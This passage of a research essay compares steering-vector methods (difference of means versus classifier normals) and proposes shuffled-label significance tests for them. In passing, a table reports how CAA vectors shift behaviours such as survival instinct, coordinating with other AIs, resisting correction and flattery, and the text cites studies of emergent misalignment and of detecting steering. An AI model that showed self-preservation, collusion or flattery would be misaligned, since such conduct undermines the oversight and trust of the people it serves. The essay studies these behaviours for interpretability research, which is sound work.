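| None | 30.5% | 25.7% | 0 |
| Random | 31.2% | 25.8% | 0.02 |
| CCS | 33.4% | 26.2% | 0.06 |
| Probe weights | 34.8% | 27.0% | 0.06 |
| Difference of means | 42.3% | 28.8% | 0.27 |

The last column is the KL divergence, which measures how far the steered model's next-token predictions are from the original model's. The difference of means raised the main score by 11.8 points, compared with 4.3 for the probe weights, but it also changed the model's predictions more.

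Part of the reason may be the size of the push, which ITI sets to α times the standard deviation of the activations along the chosen direction. In the two-unit example, this standard deviation is 3.2 along the difference of means and 0.7 along the normal, because the normal cancels the noise. The same α therefore pushes 4.5 times as far along the difference of means. But tuning α for each direction should have compensated for this, and Li and colleagues also found that the difference of means tolerated stronger pushes better. They point out that a push along the probe's weights is equivalent to one step of adjusting the activation to raise the probe's estimate of truthfulness. As the change from (2, 3) to (3, 2) shows, this can raise the estimate without adding the whole concept.

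Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reached a similar conclusion in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), a study of how language models represent true and false statements. They call difference of means "mass-mean probing" and report that it identifies truth directions better than other linear probes. They tested the directions by intervening on the model as well as by reading its activations.

Nora Belrose gave a mathematical reason for this. Nobody knows exactly how a model's later layers read a concept, so the argument assumes only that they use some weight vector r that scores examples of the concept higher on average than other examples. If δ is the difference of means, then r · δ is positive, so adding δ to an activation raises the score for every such r. For any other direction u, some r fits the assumption but makes r · u negative, so adding u lowers the score. In the two-unit example, r = (1,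 2) scores the difference of means positively, but pushing along (1, −1) changes its score by 1 − 2 = −1.

This makes the difference of means the safest choice in the worst case, but another direction can work better for a particular model. If the later layers cancel the noise and read with (1, −1), a push of length one along the normal raises their score by 1.41, compared with 1 for the same push along the difference of means. The argument also assumes that the later layers read the concept linearly. The ITI results suggest that the worst case matters in practice, but they come from one model and one set of questions.

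Two papers from 2025 extended the comparison. AxBench, a benchmark with hundreds of concepts, tests whether a method can detect a concept in text and whether it can steer a model to write about it. The difference of means was about as good as a linear probe at detection and better at steering, but asking for the concept in the prompt steered the model much better than either. Shawn Im and Yixuan Li compared three ways of computing a steering vector from pairs of activations, and found that the mean of the differences worked better than the first principal component of the differences or the normal to a classifier's decision boundary.

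### Who cited whom

Pahde and colleagues cite Haufe, Kindermans and Kim, so the CAV version of the result clearly traces back to neuroimaging. They also cite papers from 2023, including one by Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg on linear representations in sequence models, but not ITI, *The Geometry of Truth* or anything by Belrose.

Li and colleagues do not cite Haufe, Kindermans, Kim or Pahde. They relate the difference of means to "whitening and coloring", a way of matching activation statistics that is also used to transfer artistic styles between images. The language-model researchers knew of each other's work, though. Li and colleagues thank Marks, and Marks and Tegmark thank Oam Patel, one of Li's co-authors. Belrose set out to explain Marks and Tegmark's result, and AxBench credits Marks and Tegmark with the difference-of-means method.

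Li and colleagues lost little by missing the earlier papers. They found the better vector with one table of experiments, most of which they would have needed anyway, because Haufe's theorem concerns where a signal appears in data and does not predict what a model will write when it is steered. But they lacked the explanation, which would have given them reason to expect the probe weights to do worse when the noise is structured.

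The harm is easier to see among researchers who kept using the classifier's normal. Pahde and colleagues found that it was still common for CAVs five years after Kindermans and colleagues had shown the problem. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues used the normal from TCAV to steer language models and did not test the difference of means in its place. A language-model researcher who followed Kim and colleagues would have started with probably the worse steering vector. The useful earlier work on this question was in neuroimaging and in the few papers that applied that work to neural networks.

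### Detection in 2025 and 2026

In theory, the classifier's weights are better for detection, because they cancel noise. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, give the rule for a related problem, which is to detect whether somebody has added a vector v to a model's activations. If the activations otherwise vary normally with covariance Σ, the best detector scores an activation h with

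score = v · Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

where μ is the activation to expect without the push. The best direction for reading v is therefore Σ⁻¹v. If v is the difference of means and Σ is the covariance within each group, this is also the formula for linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a classical linear classifier.

They also computed vectors for concepts in a language model with several methods and compared each one with a difference of means:

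| Method | Cosine similarity with the difference of means | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.856 | 31° |
| SVM normal | 0.799 | 37° |
| Ridge regression | 0.699 | 46° |
| LDA | 0.241 | 76° |
| Random direction | 0.002 | 90° |

The 45-degree angle in the two-unit example is therefore realistic for ordinary classifiers. The LDA direction, whose formula explicitly corrects for the covariance, is the furthest from the difference of means.

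The evidence on detection is mixed. Pahde and colleagues found that SVMs separated concepts better than difference of means in image classifiers, and they recommend the linear classifier's normal for deciding whether a concept is present. In AxBench, classifier weights and difference of means performed about equally. One likely explanation is that a classifier trained on a hundred or so examples can't learn the noise well enough to cancel it, because a layer with 4,096 activations has more than eight million different covariances.

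The noise can also change. In the two-unit example, the weights (1, −1) stop working if the second unit no longer tracks the noise in the first. Haufe and colleagues often saw filters change quite a lot even within one recording session of the same person, while the patterns stayed fairly stable. They suggest keeping the pattern and computing a new filter from it with the covariance of the new data. For language models, this would mean keeping the difference of means v and recomputing Σ⁻¹v whenever the kind of text changes.

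### Steering in 2025 and 2026

The difference of means steered better than the classifier's normal in the comparisons in ITI, AxBench, and Im and Li's work. Its advantage may depend on tuning. Robertson and colleagues warn that tests such as AxBench, which fix one or a few layers for all concepts, can make a good vector look bad because the layer or strength was badly chosen. In ITI, Li and colleagues tuned the strength for each direction but chose the heads by probe accuracy.

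The difference of means also picks up any signal correlated with the concept. White found this in 2016, when his smile vector also changed the apparent gender of a face. The noise in the two-unit example was balanced. If instead 90% of the concept examples had noise of 3 and 10% had −3, while the other examples stayed balanced, the difference of means would be (4.4, 2.4), about 29 degrees from the concept. Haufe's conversion does not fix this, because a pattern also includes correlated signals.

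Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, measured how topic imbalance in the training data affects steering. For ten AxBench concepts, they built training sets in which about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics. They tested a vector equal to the average for the concept minus the average over all concepts. It had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic direction, and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306.

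The remedy keeps this difference but projects it onto the directions in which activations are large for the target concept and small for the other concepts. The projected vector had a similarity of only 0.07 with the topic direction and scored 0.543 on the skewed data, without using topic labels. Across three language models, it beat the ordinary difference of means on AxBench by 75% to 151%. Prompting still did better, scoring 0.97 against 0.78 on Llama-3.1-8B.

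This result complicates the case for the difference of means, because the covariance of the activations, which a classifier uses and a difference of means ignores, also helps with steering. But using the covariance to erase noise can distort the concept vector. Erasing the noise direction (1, 1) from the correct concept vector (1, 0) leaves (0.5, −0.5), which is the classifier's normal again. The concept vector stays unchanged only when the noise lies at right angles to it. Xenos and colleagues compared their vector with six other steering methods, but none of the six was a classifier's normal, so their tests do not show how much of the gain a well-trained classifier would also have achieved.

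## What steering research uses in place of TCAV's test, 2023–2026

Any two groups of texts yield a difference of means, so researchers who steer language models face the problem that Kim and colleagues designed their significance test for. Instead of using such a test, most of them add the vector to the model's activations and accept it if what the model writes changes as expected.

### Four kinds of experiment

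Zou and colleagues set out this approach most systematically, as part of RepE. They sort the evidence for a reading vector into four kinds of experiment:

| Kind | What the researcher does | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Scores new texts with the vector and measures accuracy | The vector tracks the concept | Whether the model uses it |
| Manipulation | Adds or subtracts the vector and compares the output with a baseline | The vector affects the output | Whether another vector would do the same |
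| Termination | Removes the vector's direction and measures the loss of performance | The model needs the direction | Whether removing any direction would hurt |
| Recovery | Removes the concept completely, then puts the vector's part back | The vector is enough to restore the behaviour | Whether the removal was complete |

"Representation Engineering" (2023) mainly reports correlation and manipulation experiments. TCAV's derivative is a manipulation experiment with a very small push, and amnesic probing is a termination experiment.

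A termination experiment can miss a direction that matters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistics in the field, cites networks whose behaviour survived the removal of a component because other pathways compensated. A recovery experiment can succeed with a meaningless direction. In the smile example, removing v from the activation (5, 5) gives (0.8, −0.6), and adding back 7v restores (5, 5), so the behaviour returns whatever v stands for. Zou and colleagues ask for complete removal of the concept, which would avoid this, but it is hard to know when a removal is complete.

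For manipulation experiments, they ask for a comparison with "a baseline condition" but do not specify which one. Researchers usually choose the unsteered model. That comparison shows that the vector had an effect, but not that the effect depended on the vector's direction.

One correlation result from Zou and colleagues fills a gap in TCAV's test, which reuses the same concept pictures in every run. They built truthfulness vectors from three separate sources: 50 exam questions, a handful of model-written examples, and six standard question-and-answer pairs matched with false answers. All three vectors did about equally well on TruthfulQA. Three sources are too few for a null distribution, but a direction that reflected the quirks of one source would probably have done badly on TruthfulQA.

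### When a change in behaviour is enough

Kim and colleagues worried that a concept vector might be meaningless. Steering gives good evidence against this when it produces a specific behaviour that is otherwise rare. For example, a meaningless vector would be very unlikely to make GPT-2-XL mention weddings in nine texts out of ten.

Many behaviours of interest are less distinctive. When a model must answer "A" or "B", or either refuse or comply, its behaviour can shift in only two ways. Almost any disturbance will shift it one way or the other, so about half of all meaningless vectors will shift it the way the researcher hoped.

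Fonseca Rivera and Africa provide evidence that random vectors do change outputs, in a study of models trained to report when somebody has steered them. Their Gemma 2 model never reported a vector when none was added, but it reported one in 6% of trials with a random vector of the same length as a real one, even after training on examples that taught it to ignore random vectors. In another test, they added vectors just before the end of the network. The model's probability of reporting a vector was nearly the same with the concept vector (0.326) as with random noise of the same length (0.309), and both were below its probability with no vector added.

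Strong steering also damages the model's text. At the highest strength Fonseca Rivera and Africa tried on one model, 55% of its answers were incoherent. A grader that counted every non-refusal as compliance would score such answers as successful steering.

A random-direction control guards against these mistakes, but it is easier to beat than it looks. For a small push, the change in the model's score is approximately

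change = α × (g · v)

where α is the strength of the push, v is the direction scaled to length one, and g is the gradient of the score. In a layer with 4,096 activations, g · v for a random v is typically about 1/64 of the length of g, because 64 is the square root of 4,096. Nearly any direction computed from real texts will point more towards g than that, including directions that stand for the wrong thing. Random vectors were a weak comparison for the same reason in Pfau and colleagues' tests on image classifiers.

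### The checks in ActAdd, ITI and CAA

Turner and colleagues report p-values for ActAdd, but for a different question. They drew 1,000 prompts at random from a standard collection, repeated this five times, and used a t-test to compare ActAdd's toxicity scores with those of the best rival method. With the OPT language model, ActAdd scored 0.112, against 0.122 for the rival and 0.134 without steering. They took some of the rivals' scores from earlier papers.

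This test shows that the advantage over the rival is unlikely to depend on which prompts were drawn. All five draws use the same vector, so the test does not show how a vector built from a different or meaningless pair of prompts would have performed. ActAdd also made OPT's text less fluent (13.8 against 8.9, where lower is better). The paper's main text includes no comparison with a random vector of equal length, which would have shown whether any vector that made OPT's text less fluent also made it less toxic.

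They disclosed that they tried several prompt pairs until the results looked good, and that they printed the most compelling of three outputs for each demonstration. They fixed the sampling settings before the experiments, and the demonstrations still worked with settings recommended by an outside researcher who did not know the original ones. The search over layers and strengths had fewer safeguards. It usually covered layers 6 to 24 and strengths 3 to 20, or 342 combinations if one tries every whole number, and they note that they lack complete statistics for it.

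Li and colleagues included a random direction in their tests of ITI, and it left the main score almost unchanged. But even at its best strength, it changed the model's predictions much less than the difference-of-means direction did, so the comparison does not show how a random direction that changed them as much would have affected the score.

For CAA, Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer and measured the effect on the same 50 held-out questions per behaviour that they used for the results. The reported effects may therefore be slightly too large, because the best layer scores highest partly by chance. The main text reports no tests with random directions or shuffled labels, and no correction for the search over layers. The researchers rescaled the seven vectors to a common length before applying the multipliers, so a multiplier of 1 does not correspond exactly to the average difference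 between the two answers, although the formula alone suggests that it does.

Their design does allow a useful check, because they both added and subtracted each vector. Half the gap between the two results measures the effect of the vector's direction. The average of the two results, minus the unsteered result, measures what any push along that line did, whichever way it pointed. For the 13-billion-weight model, in percentage points, this gives:

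| Behaviour | Effect of direction | Effect of pushing either way |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| Accepting correction | 19 | 7 |
| Hallucination | 18 | 6 |
| Preferring a reward now | 11 | 6 |
| Survival instinct | 17.5 | 10.5 |
| Flattery | 2 | −5 |
| Refusal | 15 | −7 |

The effect of direction is larger for six of the seven behaviours. For flattery, pushing either way lowered the probability, and the direction made little difference. (Part of the last column may arise because probabilities cannot go below 0 or above 1.)

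The effect of direction is positive in all seven rows. If the vectors were meaningless and each pointed the right way with probability one half, the chance of this would be 1 in 128. The search over layers weakens this argument, because with 40 independent layers the chance that at least one would get all seven right is 27%. But the layers are not independent, since neighbouring ones behave alike, and it is hard to explain by luck why all seven effects peaked at similar depths in both models. CAA's vectors are almost certainly not meaningless, although Panickssery and colleagues never ran a test designed to show it.

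### Checks in 2026

Zero-strength runs remain a common control. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a study of language models that respond in sharply different ways, computed a steering vector as the difference of means between two groups of test items. It used half of the 100 items to build the vector and half to test it. The model always chose its most probable next token, so any difference between outputs came from the steering strength. The zero-strength run also showed whether the steered model still behaved like the one that had produced the original responses. Such a run can reveal faults in the experimental setup, but it cannot detect a meaningless vector because no vector is applied.

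They chose layer 40 because it was in the middle of the range where a probe was accurate, rather than choosing the layer where steering was strongest. This avoids reporting the best of many steering results, which may be best only by chance.

Robertson and colleagues, who follow the Persona Vectors procedure, repeat their search over layers and strengths with three random seeds. Their main result for each concept is the best of its 50 trials. If a vector has no effect and the judge's scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 4 points, the best of 50 independent trials will average about 9 points above the true value. Repeating the search with new seeds shows how much the best score varies, but it doesn't remove this upward bias. Grading the chosen layer and strength again on new questions would remove it.

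The most careful statistics in this group are in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of models that misbehave broadly after narrow training. The researchers use randomization tests instead of t-tests. For paired measurements, they randomly flip the sign of each difference and average the results, repeating this 10,000 times to see how often chance gives an average as large as the real one. For unpaired measurements, they shuffle the group labels.

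They also explain that such a test is weak when there are only five paired differences. There are 32 ways to assign the signs, and when all five differences have the same sign, two of those ways (all unchanged and all flipped) give an average as extreme as the observed one. The p-value therefore cannot fall below 2/32, about 0.06, however large the effect. In such cases they rely on a minimum effect size fixed in advance and treat the p-value as supporting evidence. These tests rearrange existing measurements, so they address whether an effect is larger than chance variation. Testing whether a direction is better than one learned from meaningless labels would require shuffling the labels and recomputing the direction each time.

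### Averages that hide reversals

A steering vector can have a convincing average effect and still fail on many inputs. If steering raises the probability of a behaviour by 0.3 on 70 questions and lowers it by 0.2 on 30, the average gain is 0.15, which is easily significant in a t-test with enough questions.

*Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan et al., 2024) was the first paper to study this variation from one example to the next. Some concepts could not be steered, and some vectors produced the opposite of the intended behaviour. Much of the unreliability came from biases towards particular answer tokens or positions, and simple changes to the training examples did not remove it. The vectors also generalised less well to behaviours the model did not normally show, which are often the ones people want to add.

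Braun investigated what predicts such failures. He made CAA vectors for 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality, using the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 Chat. Steering was more reliable when the differences between the paired activations pointed in similar directions, and when the activations for the two kinds of answer were well separated along the steering vector. Two groups whose average scores differ by 5 hardly overlap if the standard deviation within each group is 1, but overlap heavily if it is 5. Researchers can measure both properties before steering.

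He also made vectors for the same behaviour from seven types of prompt. They pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. Successful steering is therefore poor evidence that a vector is *the* direction for a behaviour.

Braun concludes that steering fails when no single straight direction fits how the model represents the behaviour. Robertson and colleagues think a useful direction usually exists and that researchers often miss it by testing the wrong layer or strength. The two explanations are partly compatible, because Robertson and colleagues also found that inconsistent differences go with lower steering scores, which supports Braun. But this link accounts for only about a fifth of the variation between concepts, so search problems and causes that neither study measured could also contribute.

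*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) offers another explanation for reversals. Suppose a behavioural loss is low when the model behaves as intended. The change in loss after a push of strength α along v is approximately

change in loss = α × (g · v) + ½ × α² × c

where g is the gradient of the loss and c is its curvature along v. If g · v = −0.2 and c = 0.1, a push of 1 lowers the loss by 0.15, a push of 4 leaves it unchanged, and a push of 6 raises it by 0.6. TCAV measures only the first term, so it would predict an improvement at every strength. The curvature term is also the same for v and −v, like the effect of pushing either way in the CAA table.

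The researchers call directions with high curvature "sharp". Steering along these directions reversed the intended behaviour in every condition tested, on 53% to 100% of inputs. Removing the sharp part of a steering vector barely changed it (the cosine similarity with the original stayed above 0.974) but cut its curvature by a median factor of 4. In the example, a fourfold cut in c, from 0.1 to 0.025, would make a push of 6 lower the loss by 0.75 instead of raising it.

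The anti-steering rate, the share of inputs that move the wrong way, is closely related to the TCAV score. A rate of 53% corresponds to a score of 0.47 computed with a finite push instead of a derivative. Steering researchers who measured reliability input by input arrived at nearly the same statistic as Kim and colleagues, and almost exactly the one that Pfau and colleagues had used for RCAV.

### The dead salmon

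In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found regions of its brain that seemed to respond. They had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports a similar result for a version of the language model BERT with random weights, which had learned nothing. When the model was given 300 film-review sentences, several components of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive (p < 0.05, uncorrected), and a simple probe predicted the sentiment better than chance.

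A correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations, but the probe's success may well be real. Random weights still pass on information about which words are in a sentence, and words such as "awful" reveal the sentiment. Alain and Bengio's probe on an untrained network succeeded in a similar way. Such a probe does better than guessing, but would do no better than the same probe on a randomised network.

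The paper therefore recommends that researchers compare each finding with an explicit null hypothesis. Its examples include the same network with random weights, a network with one block of weights reset, a random rotation of the activations, and shuffled labels. Random weights test whether training put the information there, and shuffled labels test whether the method would have found something in noise. Been Kim, who co-wrote the TCAV paper, also co-wrote the 2018 study that randomised networks' weights and showed that some saliency maps still looked much the same.

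A randomised model is a better null for reading vectors than for steering vectors, because it writes nonsense, and nobody can judge whether steering made nonsense more polite, for example. Shuffled labels work as a null for both kinds of vector.

There is a reasonable case against requiring such tests. A p-value shows whether an effect is detectable, and with enough data almost any effect is, as the arithmetic for TCAV's t-test showed. Someone who wants fewer toxic replies needs to know how far toxicity falls on new prompts and how much worse the writing gets. That person would be happy to use even a random vector if it lowered toxicity without harming the text.

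The position paper accepts usefulness as a good standard but argues that a benchmark without a null or a measure of uncertainty "can still return dead salmons". It exempts exploratory work, in which researchers are still looking for hypotheses to test.

Which argument is stronger depends on the claim. If the claim is that a vector reduces toxicity, the size of the effect on new prompts matters most, and a good test compares the vector with other ways to get the same result, such as prompting. A large effect is not enough to show that a vector represents honesty, or that the model uses it when deciding whether to lie. Steering papers often make both kinds of claim from the same experiment.

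### A shuffled-label test for steering vectors

Pfau and colleagues' test for image classifiers carries over to contrast pairs with small changes. For a vector like CAA's, it would work as follows:

1. Choose the pairs, the layer, the strength, the test questions and the measure of success in advance. Compute the real vector and its effect on the test questions.
2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide which text counts as the positive one. This flips the sign of about half of the differences.
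3. Average the differences again, rescale the result to the length of the real vector, and measure its effect with the same strength and questions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times. The p-value is

 p = (1 + number of shuffled vectors whose effect is at least as large as the real one) ÷ (B + 1)

If 2 of 99 vectors computed from shuffled labels score at least as high as the real one, p is (2 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.03. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* (2026), a paper on general statistics, gives this formula. Adding 1 to both counts includes the real labelling as one of the possible arrangements, so p can never be zero. The test requires recomputing the vector after every shuffle. *Beyond Perfect Scores* (2026) applies the same rule to ordinary classifiers by training a new one on every shuffled dataset.

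Rescaling matters because shuffled differences largely cancel when averaged. In the honesty example with two statements, the differences were (3, 4) and (1, 0). Their average is (2, 2), with length 2.8, but flipping the second difference gives an average of (1, 2), with length 2.2. The gap grows with more pairs. If 100 differences of length one have an average cosine similarity of 0.3, their mean has a length of about 0.55, but only about 0.1 after random flips. Without rescaling, the real vector would be more than five times as long as the shuffled one and could outperform it for that reason alone.

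Shuffled vectors are also a harder baseline than random directions, because they come from the same activations. In the example with 100 differences, suppose that each difference consists of a shared part and an unrelated remainder. Half of the shuffled vectors then have a cosine similarity of at least 0.4 with the shared direction, pointing either towards it or away from it. The real vector has a similarity of 0.99, so it should rank first if the effect grows with the size of the push along the shared direction. A moderate strength is better for testing, because if the strength is so high that even a weakly aligned vector makes the model refuse every request, many shuffled vectors will tie with the real one and a good vector will fail the test.

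The number of pairs limits how low the test's p-value can go. Two pairs allow only four arrangements, so p cannot fall below 0.25. ActAdd uses a single pair, which allows only the vector and its opposite, so it would need a different null, such as the differences between randomly chosen words. CAA uses hundreds of pairs, which is more than enough.

### The cost of searching layers

Steps 1 to 4 assume that the researcher tests one layer. If she searches 20 layers at the 5% level, the Bonferroni correction gives a threshold of 0.05 ÷ 20 = 0.0025. The smallest possible p-value with B shuffles is 1/(B + 1), so she needs at least 399 shuffles for each layer to reach 0.0025. With only 399, the real vector must beat all of them.

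It is cheaper to repeat the whole search for each shuffle. The researcher tries every shuffled vector at all 20 layers, keeps its best result, and compares the best real result with the best shuffled ones. No further correction is necessary, because the shuffled vectors had the same opportunity to be lucky. With 50 multiple-choice questions per run, the minimum costs of the shuffles are:

| Procedure at the 5% level | Shuffles | Steered runs | Answers to generate |
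|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, fixed in advance | 19 | 19 | 950 |
| 20 layers, Bonferroni correction | 399 for each layer | 7,980 | 399,000 |
| 20 layers, search repeated for each shuffle | 19 | 380 | 19,000 |
| 20 layers and 9 strengths, search repeated | 19 | 3,420 | 171,000 |

For multiple-choice questions, each answer takes one pass through the model, so even the larger totals are manageable. They are much harder to run when the model writes full replies and another model grades them. Nineteen shuffles is the minimum, and 99 would make the result depend less on one lucky shuffle.

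Choosing a layer to suit the real vector makes the comparison with shuffled vectors unfair, even if the choice is made on separate questions. A meaningless vector that happens to increase refusals at layer 14 will probably do so on new questions too, so picking layer 14 for that reason gives it an advantage the shuffled vectors lack. *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes* gives the general rule that researchers may choose settings in advance or from the data without labels, but if they choose them to favour the real labels, they must repeat the selection for each shuffle. The rule also covers a layer chosen for a probe's accuracy, because the probe learned from the labels. Fonseca Rivera and Africa added their vectors about two-thirds of the way through each model, following earlier work. With a layer fixed this way, the 19 shuffles are enough.

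### What a pass would leave open

Like RCAV's test, this test fixes the flaw in TCAV's t-test that lets a random concept set pass, so the false-positive rate would stay at 5%.

A vector can still pass the shuffle test because of something other than the behaviour it is named after. Suppose that in 80 of 100 questions the answer showing the behaviour is "A". The real vector will then also push the model towards the letter "A", and on test questions with the same imbalance it will beat the shuffled vectors, most of which have a weaker push towards "A". Balancing the letters in the test questions would reveal this. The researcher could also allow only shuffles that keep the "positive" answer at "A" in 80 of the 100 pairs, so that every shuffled vector contains the same letter bias. Both checks require the researcher to think of the letter first, just as Nicolson and colleagues had to think of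 triangles before they could find them in the vector for "red".
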